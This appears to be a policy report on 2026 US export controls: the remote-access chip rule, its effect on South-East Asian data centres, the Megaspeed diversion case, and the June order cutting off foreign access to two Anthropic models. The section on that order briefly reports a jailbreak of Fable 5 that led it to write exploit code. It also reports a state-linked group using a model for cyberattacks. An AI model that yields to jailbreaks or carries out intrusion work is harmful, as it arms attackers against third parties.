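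BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it is in force during the public comment period, which ends on 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations says they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. The rule uses "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" throughout because an executive order requires the term.

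An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides a significant volume of compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or Country Group D:5, which includes China. Under US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter cannot protect itself by not asking who the data centre's customers are. BIS will consider applications case by case.

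The rule applies based on where the customer has its headquarters, whichever foreign country the data centre is in. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, described the rule as restricting sales to data centres in arms-embargoed countries, but earlier rules already covered those sales. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, reported that the rule treats remote access as an export. Strictly, the rule still regulates the export or transfer of the chips, and makes the licence depend on who will use them.

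A volume of compute counts as significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 TPP in total. The law firm alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) explains that this compute can be at a single data centre or across "linked data centres", sites networked to share work and data as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot stay under the threshold by dividing one cluster between two connected buildings.

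The licensing duty continues after the chips arrive. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later begins to supply a Chinese company above the threshold, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get a licence.

Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". Some shipments already on their way have until 21 December 2026 to arrive. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also makes contestable claims about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia warned customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients.

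The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that online retailers and social media companies use to suggest products or posts, which BIS considers a smaller threat to national security. The exemption protects a large business but makes the requirement harder to enforce, because the same GPUs can switch from ranking videos to training a language model. The operator would have to check what its customer was running.

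Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. BIS says these countries carry a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. The rule also restores older licence requirements for several other groups of countries.

Companies with headquarters in the United States do not need this country licence if the exporter files regular reports, which Stan describes as monthly. An American cloud company can therefore bring chips into Malaysia if the exporter reports them, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for a licence. This exemption does not cover the rule on Chinese customers, so the American company would still need a licence to supply them above the threshold.

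Chip factories and packaging companies must presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data centre chip unless they can show otherwise. The rule gives them fewer ways to show this when the chip's designer comes from a country subject to a licence requirement. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to have AI chips made abroad through a designer in Singapore, but it also affects genuine Singaporean designers.

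The repeal of the Diffusion Rule formally removes the country tiers, the caps and category 4E091. US export regulations therefore no longer have a standing category for AI model weights, although the government had cut off foreign access to two AI models by order in June 2026. The foreign direct product rule for advanced chips still applies worldwide.

BIS also says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and that it may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements.

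### What the threshold allows

At 15,800 TPP each, 12,000,000 TPP is about 760 H200s, or about 330 of the newer B200s. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 760 H200s for 100 days and gets 40 percent of their peak performance. With 16-bit numbers, the calculation is:

760 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations

With 8-bit numbers, which some developers now use for much of their training, the total doubles to about 5 × 10²⁴ operations. Reaching 10²⁶ would take the developer more than five years with 8-bit numbers and more than ten with 16-bit numbers.

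A developer can still do a lot below the threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training V3, its leading model in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. At the same efficiency, 760 H200s could complete that training in about five months. By the previous section's estimate for health workers, they could also handle the average load of about 1.6 million people. The threshold therefore blocks frontier-scale training far more effectively than it blocks inference or the training of smaller models.

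TPP measures how much computing power a customer has at any moment, not how long it keeps the chips. A company that rents 750 H200s all year stays below the limit, while one that rents 5,000 for a weekend exceeds it.

The rule is less clear about how to count several Chinese customers at one site. Suppose ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 200 H200s. None is near the threshold if it applies to each company separately, but the data centre is at more than twice the limit if it applies to all of them together. The rule's preamble refers in one place to compute for "an entity" and in others to "companies". Wiley uses the singular in its summary and Morrison Foerster the plural. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on how the rule adds up compute, and that operators with several sites consider separating their Chinese customers from the rest. Until BIS clarifies the point,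 a cautious operator would count all the Chinese customers at a site together.

As of early December 2026, a Chinese company has these routes to advanced American chips:

| Route | Position |
|---|---|
| Buy H200s from the United States for use in China | Licence needed, decided case by case |
| Buy faster chips, such as the B200, for use in China | Licence needed, normally refused |
| Buy chips for its own data centre in a third country | Licence needed, normally refused |
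| Rent more than 12,000,000 TPP in a third country | Supplier needs a licence, decided case by case |
| Rent less than that in a third country | No licence needed under the remote access rule |
| Use a data centre inside the United States | Outside the remote access rule |

The last row follows from the rule's legal basis. Moving a chip between two buildings in the United States is not an export, so there is no transaction to license. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research company SemiAnalysis, points out that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

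### How much American compute reaches China

Nanos and colleagues say that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, as at the Colossus data centre in 2025, this would be about a million H100s, or fewer if many are newer models. The estimate comes from their company's data, which it sells to subscribers and has not published in full.

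Their public evidence is trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. This gap alone does not prove smuggling, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them. If a Taiwanese server reached China through Malaysia, China would count it as an import from Taiwan, while Taiwan would count it as an export to Malaysia. It might also be an ordinary server that needs no licence.

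The prices are stronger evidence. Servers that reached China through Indonesia and Malaysia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, and the average rose sharply in 2026. Such prices are normal for a server with eight advanced GPUs but rare for an ordinary one. The team estimates the suspicious trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. If every unit was an eight-chip server worth $400,000, this would be about 220,000 chips, drawing roughly a third of a gigawatt. The public figures therefore make large-scale smuggling likely, but outsiders cannot check the evidence for most of the 1.5 gigawatts.

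US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing Nvidia chips to China, and Johnson cites reports that its deals with Nvidia were worth $12 billion. Nobody has shown publicly how many of these chips reached China.

Rented compute is harder to count because no chip crosses a border, but the reaction to the new rule gives some idea of its scale. By early December, SemiAnalysis was tracking $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers had delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. At Colossus's price of $35,000 a chip, that sum would buy about 360,000 chips, but cloud contracts can run for several years and some of the business may only be delayed.

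### Arguments for and against the controls

Supporters can point out that China has less compute than the United States, which holds back Chinese research as well as training. BIS argues that models trained on American chips could help China's military and intelligence services, for example with weapons design or cyber-espionage. On this view, a control on sales makes little sense if a company barred from buying the chips can rent them across the border.

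The gap does not show how much the controls achieved, because the United States was well ahead before 2022 and nobody knows how many chips China would have bought without the controls. The evidence is consistent with the controls having made compute scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers without cutting them off.

Critics of the remote access rule can argue that renting chips to Chinese customers is safer than selling them. The operator of a foreign data centre can keep records of its customers and cut off their access, but the US government cannot switch off an H200 once it is in Shanghai. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese labs may respond to the rule by training at home and running their models abroad. Training, the most sensitive work, would then happen where the United States can see least of it. Losing foreign supply also gives Chinese customers more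 reason to buy Chinese chips.

The rules are also inconsistent. BIS may license hundreds of thousands of H200s for China itself, yet a data centre in Thailand needs a licence to rent 800 of them to a Chinese company. One defence is that sales to China come with laboratory tests, volume limits and a payment to the US government, while rentals had no conditions. But if the aim is to limit Chinese training, the number of H200s licensed for China could easily matter more than the rental threshold.

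For other countries, the main drawback is uncertainty. In under two years, the rules for a Malaysian data centre company changed from a national cap that never took effect, to no cap, to a licence requirement for every advanced chip. Its American competitor only has to report its imports. This difference favours American operators, which already have a strong position abroad.

### Bills before Congress

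Congress is considering laws that would go further. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would let BIS regulate remote access without tying each licence to a shipment of chips. BIS rules could therefore cover Chinese customers of data centres in the United States. The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking equipment. *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win* (Martindale, 2026) reported in June that the Act remained a source of tension with the Netherlands, home of the equipment maker ASML, even after the country joined Pax Silica, an American-led chip alliance.

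The Chip Security Act, which senators introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. One method is to time how long a chip takes to respond to a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. That rules out mainland China, which is nearly twice as far.

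Such a check would make it much harder to move chips from Malaysia to China unnoticed, though a smuggler could still disconnect the chips, which would then stop reporting. It would not reveal a Chinese customer who rents chips that stay in Malaysia. It could also put off some buyers. CNAS reports that foreign governments already fear that American technology companies have "kill switches" in their products.

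## Malaysia and Singapore: hosting compute for others

Malaysia and Singapore host two of Asia's biggest clusters of data centres, but neither country has a frontier AI developer. Foreign companies run or rent much of the capacity. Both governments also want their own AI, for which they depend on American chips.

### How Johor grew

Singapore was South-East Asia's main data centre location in 2019, when its government stopped approving new sites because they used so much land and electricity. It ended the pause in 2022 but still rations capacity. In 2023 it awarded about 80 megawatts to four bidders: Microsoft, the American operator Equinix, the Chinese operator GDS, and a partnership between the Australian operator AirTrunk and ByteDance, the Chinese parent company of TikTok. In 2024 the government put Singapore's total capacity at more than 1,400 megawatts and planned to add at least 300.

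Developers who could not build in Singapore went across a narrow strait to the Malaysian state of Johor, which had more land and power available. Johor has drawn $35 billion in investment since the pause, according to Gulf Times' *Malaysia’s data centre boom faces scrutiny over power, water, community impact* (2026).

Estimates of South-East Asia's data centre capacity vary widely. *Southeast Asia data centre investment to hit $35bn by 2031* (Stan, 2026) reports a market research firm's estimate that the region has about 6,000 megawatts planned, four times what it now runs, with the most planned in Malaysia. That implies about 1,500 megawatts in operation across the region, barely more than the Singaporean government counted in Singapore alone. The two sources must define capacity differently. Some of the planned sites may also never open.

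DayOne, a Singapore-based company that began as the international arm of GDS, is one of the biggest data centre developers in Johor. In October 2026 seven banks lent it another 15 billion ringgit, which brought the financing for its Johor sites to 30 billion ringgit, or about $7.3 billion. Hsiao (2026), in *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion*, puts DayOne's billed capacity at more than 1,000 megawatts, which may include sites outside Johor. At the Colossus data centre's 1.5 kilowatts per chip, that capacity could power about 670,000 H100s, more than three times as many as Colossus held in March 2025. Much of it probably runs ordinary cloud services instead.

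A developer like DayOne typically supplies the building, power and cooling, and its tenants install their own servers. The tenants therefore decide how to use the chips, and the host country earns most of its data-centre income from construction, land, electricity and taxes.

Johor bears the burden of hosting these data centres. The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie forecasts that they could account for about 40 percent of the state's electricity demand by 2035, as Hsiao (2026) reports in *Johor's power grid faces mounting strain as data centre pipeline expands*. In 2026 residents protested against a data centre complex in Johor, the first such protests in Malaysia, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026).

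### How far Chinese developers relied on the region

There is no reliable public count of how much computing power Chinese companies rented in Malaysia and Singapore before November 2026, but several press reports and official statements show that some used the region for serious AI work. In 2024 Malaysia's trade minister said ByteDance planned to invest about 10 billion ringgit in an AI hub in the country. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in South-East Asian data centres, while DeepSeek still trained in China.

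The Wall Street Journal described two cases in 2025. In the first, four engineers from a Chinese company flew to Kuala Lumpur with 60 hard drives holding 4,800 terabytes of training data. They used about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips to build a model, and planned to take the results home. If each server had eight H100s, the project would have used about 38 million TPP, three times the threshold in the November 2026 rule.

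In the second case, an Indonesian telecoms company bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips for a data centre in Jakarta, with a Shanghai AI start-up as the customer. If each chip has the B200's rating, the total is about seven times the threshold. Neither case involved smuggling chips into China. But both projects were far smaller than a leading American cluster, and press reports tend to pick out unusual cases.

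Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, regards the region as a major source of compute for Chinese laboratories. Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* (2026) reports his view that Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia face restrictions because they served as transshipment networks. Transshipment is a different problem from renting, because it sends the chip to China instead of leaving it in Johor.

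### Malaysia's permits, and two kinds of national AI

On 14 July 2025, Malaysia introduced its own chip controls. Anyone who exports high-performance American AI chips from Malaysia, or moves them through the country, needs a permit and must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. The trade ministry relied on the Strategic Trade Act of 2010, whose catch-all power covers goods that are not on Malaysia's list of controlled items.

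The permit rule relies on exporters to declare chips honestly, and it does not cover Chinese customers who rent them in Johor. It also did not clearly stop the suspicious server trade that SemiAnalysis found, which was still going on in 2026.

Malaysia also wants compute for its own use. Its 2026 budget set aside 2 billion ringgit (about $490 million at the exchange rate in the DayOne loan) for a "sovereign AI cloud". If the government spent all the money on hardware at $35,000 a chip, it would get about 14,000 chips, or 7 percent of the number in Colossus in March 2025. That would be plenty for public services and fine-tuning, but too few to keep up with frontier developers.

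Private companies build most of the models. YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate that runs Nvidia systems in Johor, launched a Malay-language model called ILMU in August 2025. Malaysia has also considered Chinese hardware. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced plans for 3,000 of Huawei's AI chips, but the minister's office withdrew the remarks a day later.

Singapore has concentrated on languages that the large developers serve poorly. AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, publishes SEA-LION, a family of open-weight models for languages such as Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese and Tamil. It trained an early version, with about 7 billion parameters, from scratch on roughly 1 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb for training, this took:

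6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 10¹² ≈ 4.2 × 10²² operations

The team used 256 Nvidia A100s, an older chip, rented from Amazon's cloud for about three weeks. Running at 40 percent of peak performance, 760 H200s could repeat the job in under two days. A 10²⁶-operation run is about 2,400 times as large as the team's.

Later versions of SEA-LION adapt open-weight models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. This gives Singapore better models for less money, but SEA-LION can improve only as fast as foreign companies publish good models. The data centres in Singapore do little to reduce this dependence, because the programme needs few chips.

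### The Megaspeed investigation

The best-known suspected case of diversion involves Megaspeed, a company that rents out Nvidia chips. According to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), its reported assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024. If the $3 billion were all AI hardware at $35,000 a chip, it would amount to about 86,000 chips.

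Yet Megaspeed's cash flow statement for 2024 records only $844,555 spent on investments. The company must have acquired nearly all of its new assets without paying cash that year, perhaps on credit or through leases. This raises the question of who financed them, but it is not evidence that any chips went to China.

The US government opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. Singapore's police said in October 2025 that they were investigating suspected breaches of domestic law. In November 2026, American authorities confirmed that the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*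 (2026).

On 23 November BIS filed a rule that put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist. Exporters now need a licence to send them any item covered by US export rules, and BIS will refuse applications by default. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews.

The central allegation, that Megaspeed passed restricted chips to buyers in China, remains unproven. BIS added the company to the Entity List because of a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). Megaspeed says that it cooperated with American inspections and takes export controls seriously. It has hired an American law firm to count its GPUs, according to the Singapore broadcaster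 CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). If outsiders can check it, that count could show whether the chips are still where they should be, but not who has used them.

### After the licence requirement

A week after the country licence requirement took effect on 19 November 2026, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro, which build such servers, told buyers there that Nvidia would not let their orders ship.

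The newspaper relied on three unnamed people, and it was unclear whether Nvidia's halt to server shipments would end once the companies had worked out how to comply (The Straits Times, *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore*, 2026). Gan Kim Yong, Singapore's deputy prime minister, said on 27 November that the government had not confirmed the reports (Lim, *Singapore has not confirmed reports of Nvidia shipment halts*, 2026).

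Singapore had already begun to negotiate by 17 November, when two ministries said they were studying the rule and talking to affected companies and American officials. Josephine Teo, the digital minister, wanted "trusted access" for legitimate companies, Ng (2026) reports in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*. By the next day, Singapore and the United States had agreed to follow up on arrangements for such access, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026).

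In return, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help the United States check how companies use AI chips in Singapore. He also said Singapore would act firmly against companies that used the country to get around export controls, as Tham (2026) reports in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. Singapore's established position is that it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but prosecutes fraud and other breaches of its own laws. A buyer who lies to a supplier about where servers are going may therefore commit a crime in Singapore, but openly renting them to a Chinese company is not a crime there. Wong's offer could give American officials information about such rentals without making them illegal in Singapore.

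The other listed countries face the same pressure to cooperate. BIS says it may downgrade the export control status of a country that tolerates evasion, or put companies involved in evasion on the Entity List. Malaysia has more data centre projects at stake than Singapore, and it could extend its permit system, for example by requiring operators to report their large remote customers as well as their exports.

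Brazil is on the list for the same stated reason, a higher risk of diversion, although the reported Nvidia halt did not include it. It does have a large Chinese-owned project, a data centre in the north-eastern state of Ceará. TikTok announced plans in December 2025 to invest more than 200 billion reais in it. The remote access rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the one that chooses TikTok's videos, but BIS's summary gives no such exemption for the country licence. Brazilian companies also need a licence to buy advanced chips for purely domestic customers.

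### Security measure or advantage for American companies?

The rule may keep the region's compute from Chinese developers, mainly through its restriction on large Chinese customers. It may also give the regional market to American cloud companies, mainly through the country licence and its exemption for American companies.

The delayed and cancelled cloud contracts that SemiAnalysis has tracked are fairly strong early evidence that the rule is reducing Chinese access. Projects like those in Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta would now need a licence. But small rentals remain legal without one, and delayed contracts may resume if BIS grants licences. Less rented compute abroad could also lead to more smuggling or more purchases of H200s for use in China.

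It is too early to measure the effect on competition, but the rule clearly treats local companies worse. According to Morrison Foerster, the exemption covers chips whose final recipient or end user has its headquarters or ultimate parent company in the United States. The effect on a Malaysian company therefore depends on its business:

| Company in Malaysia | Effect of the country licence |
|---|---|
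| American cloud company with its own chips | No licence needed if the exporter files reports |
| Malaysian landlord with an American tenant that brings its own chips | Can continue, because the chips go to the American tenant |
| Malaysian cloud company that buys chips to rent out | Licence needed |
| Malaysian government buying chips for its national cloud | Licence needed |

Landlords could even gain if American companies expand in Johor to take business from local rivals. Those with Chinese tenants may have to replace them, which should be easier while GPU rental prices are rising. Local cloud providers such as YTL are most at risk, because they need a steady supply of new chips and cannot promise customers a delivery date until they have a licence. Carnegie's estimates show that licensing delays can be very expensive.

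National programmes are less exposed to export controls because they need fewer chips. Singapore can keep adapting SEA-LION on rented American servers. Malaysia could also rent compute for its sovereign cloud from an American company in Johor, but American authorities could then demand the data under the CLOUD Act, which would defeat much of the cloud's purpose.

Favouring American companies has a security rationale. The US government can investigate and punish them more easily, and the largest would risk far more than one contract if their chips disappeared. But the location of a company's headquarters is a crude test of trustworthiness, since a new American start-up qualifies for the exemption and Singtel, Singapore's largest telecoms company, does not. BIS could extend the exemption to local operators that accept inspections, while restricting their sales to large Chinese customers as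 it does for American companies.

Singapore's request for trusted access could lead to an arrangement of this kind. American companies will gain only a small advantage if BIS licenses established local operators quickly, but if applications take many months, customers will probably move to American clouds, even if BIS eventually approves every application.

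## The US order that cut off foreign access to two AI models

Most countries depend on American models as well as American chips. In June 2026 the US government used export law for the first time to decide who could use a model, and two of Anthropic's models were unavailable outside the United States for almost three weeks.

### From 9 June to 1 July

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, which use it to defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people.

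At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's briefing *License to Model* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening.

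The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later said that researchers at Amazon had found a way to bypass, or "jailbreak", Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic says that the findings were minor and that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. The government presented its evidence orally, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026), so outsiders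 have little evidence for checking either account.

On 26 June, a second letter from Commerce exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It offered no exemption for Fable 5. On 30 June, Commerce withdrew the controls on both models.

| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
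|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public, worldwide | A small group of Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| From 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved US organisations, with others to follow |

After 30 June, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on which other Glasswing partners, American and foreign, would get Mythos 5 back. The government therefore kept some say over access, even without a licence requirement.

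9to5Mac reports that, as conditions of the settlement, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on procedures for future releases. Anthropic also promised government testers more access before release and a share of its compute. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

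### The "is-informed" letter

BIS usually controls a product by publishing a rule that lists the product and the destinations for which it needs a licence. It can act faster by sending an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that a particular item now needs a licence. The requirement applies at once, with no public comment period. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The letters often precede a public rule.

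Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the June letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Export regulations also let BIS require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Commerce applied this power to every foreign person, including citizens of allied countries, which Mayer Brown says it had never done before.

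Treating the use of a model as an export was also new. When someone in Paris uses Fable 5, the model runs on a server and only the answer is sent to France. As with rented chips, BIS had long advised that using software remotely is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. Cloud companies had relied on this advice for years, and it was still on BIS's website when the letter arrived.

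Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, separates three things the government might have meant to control. Export law fits a model's weights best, and the Diffusion Rule, which was later repealed, had listed them. But Anthropic doesn't send its weights to customers, so a control on weights alone would affect only its foreign staff. Some of a model's answers might also count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to build or use hacking tools, which would justify blocking those answers. To justify cutting off all foreign access, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers, which is what the two sides disagree about.

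The Remote Access Security Act adds to the doubts about Commerce's authority. The House of Representatives would have had little reason to pass a bill giving BIS the power to regulate remote use if BIS already had it. This evidence is not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

A court may never rule on whether the order was lawful. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn it, arguing that it exceeded the government's authority. Commerce withdrew the controls days after the suit became public, which may leave the judge little to decide. Anthropic chose to negotiate, and HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may get faster results that way too. An AI developer loses customers while its best model is offline, so the government can use a doubtful legal theory effectively without defending it in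 court.

The rule on foreign employees could affect who can build frontier AI, as well as who can use it. American laboratories employ many researchers who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. Rozenshtein warns that a lasting control would make these researchers much harder to recruit, and that even a short one could keep them from fixing the problem that worried the government. The exemption of 26 June removed this obstacle for Mythos 5 after two weeks.

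### Government review before release

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on reviewing powerful models before release. It directs the Treasury and two security agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days of early access, according to Compliance Week. A classified test will measure how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency will decide which models the scheme covers. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

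Anthropic had shown the government Fable 5 before releasing it, but this did not prevent the June letter. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues that companies may share less about their models' weaknesses if openness leads to a recall. But the threat of another letter gives companies a strong reason to join the review scheme, so a company could join but volunteer as little information as possible.

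The government soon intervened at a second laboratory, this time before a model's release. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes the request as the first of its kind. OpenAI released the model to about 20 partners on 26 June. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI said this was not its preferred way to release a model.

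The limits had ended by 8 July, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). A White House official denied that the administration had given OpenAI clearance, saying the company had not needed it. If so, a foreign customer left off the list had no official decision to challenge.

The remote access rule of November 2026 covers only chips, so it does not address whether using software is an export. For models, the government has published no standard for when it will cut off or restore access. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could set out the technical features that concern it and create a temporary control category for models that have them. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law. The June letter became known because Anthropic announced it. The government does not publish such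 letters, so outsiders can't be sure how many companies have received them.

### How other governments responded

European politicians treated the cut-off as proof of a danger they had warned about for years. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a nation dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight" (Rennolds, 2026, *'Wake-up call'*). A former British armed forces minister complained that British hospitals had been piloting the model, although it had been on sale for only three days.

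President Emmanuel Macron raised the issue at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June. He welcomed American recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction, according to Newsday (2026). He also warned that American AI companies could lose value if they switched access on and off. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Macron warned more broadly that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. At the summit he discussed giving trusted partners access to the most advanced models, and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed.

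France had announced some of that money the day before. Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu promised another €655 million for AI up to 2030 and said France could not depend on partners "capable of cutting off access to the Anthropic model", as ICTbusiness' *France Scraps AI Deal with Palantir in Sovereignty Push* reports. The domestic intelligence agency would also replace software from the American company Palantir with a product from its French competitor ChapsVision.

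Lecornu spoke four days after the order, and governments rarely put together a budget and a major procurement change that quickly, so the cut-off probably strengthened the case for plans that already existed. The European Commission had also presented a package on technological sovereignty before the order. The French sum is small next to the cost of frontier AI. It comes to about $790 million at $1.20 to the euro, roughly what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure each week in the third quarter of 2026.

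The European Union also tried to regain access. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was among the users that had lost the models, and the Commission held talks with the White House, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). European companies were less keen to switch to local suppliers. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* reports that they resisted calls for digital independence, warning that isolation would make them less efficient.

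### The GPS comparison

Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI with satellite navigation. Until 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, and afterwards it kept the ability to deny the signal in a crisis. They argue that the possibility of losing access was enough to make others build their own systems. Europe paid for Galileo, China developed BeiDou and Russia restored GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Europe had been allied with the United States for decades, but no promise of access is fully credible while another government can break it. Access to AI may be even harder to guarantee, because private companies own the models and have duties to their shareholders and creditors as well as to their home government.

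The comparison with GPS helps explain why allies want their own models, but it is a weaker guide to whether they will succeed. Europe could build a navigation system as good as GPS and then maintain it, whereas a frontier model soon falls behind newer ones, and the cost of the leading computing clusters has been nearly doubling every year. Most governments that want protection against losing access will therefore rely on a weaker fallback, such as an open-weight model on domestic servers.

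One reply to the argument is that the cut-off was short and fairly mild. Fable 5 was back within three weeks, few customers could have come to rely on it in the three days it had been available, and Anthropic's older models kept working. An order against a model that companies had used for a year would do much more damage. Woodward and Rogoyski concede that June 2026 may be an exception, but expect governments to reuse a tool once they have shown it works.

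American companies also earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, so they have a reason to resist long cut-offs and Washington has a reason to listen. The June order took the models away from American customers too, which was a further restraint. That restraint may not last, because Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer. If the company can separate foreign users next time, Americans will keep their access and have less reason to complain.

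The best defence of the order is that the danger was real. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used one of Anthropic's models to attack about 30 organisations, and the model did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Closed American models are also still much better at such attacks than the alternatives. In July 2026 British and American government testers ran the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 against a simulated company network. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. Keeping attackers away from the best models would therefore deny them a useful tool.

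However, nationality is a poor guide to who will attack. As written, the order applied to Legion's Canadian staff but not to an American criminal. It also cut off defenders in allied countries, who need the same abilities to find weaknesses before attackers do. The danger justified some limits on Mythos 5, and Anthropic had already imposed them. The case for withdrawing Fable 5 from every foreigner depends on evidence the government has not published.

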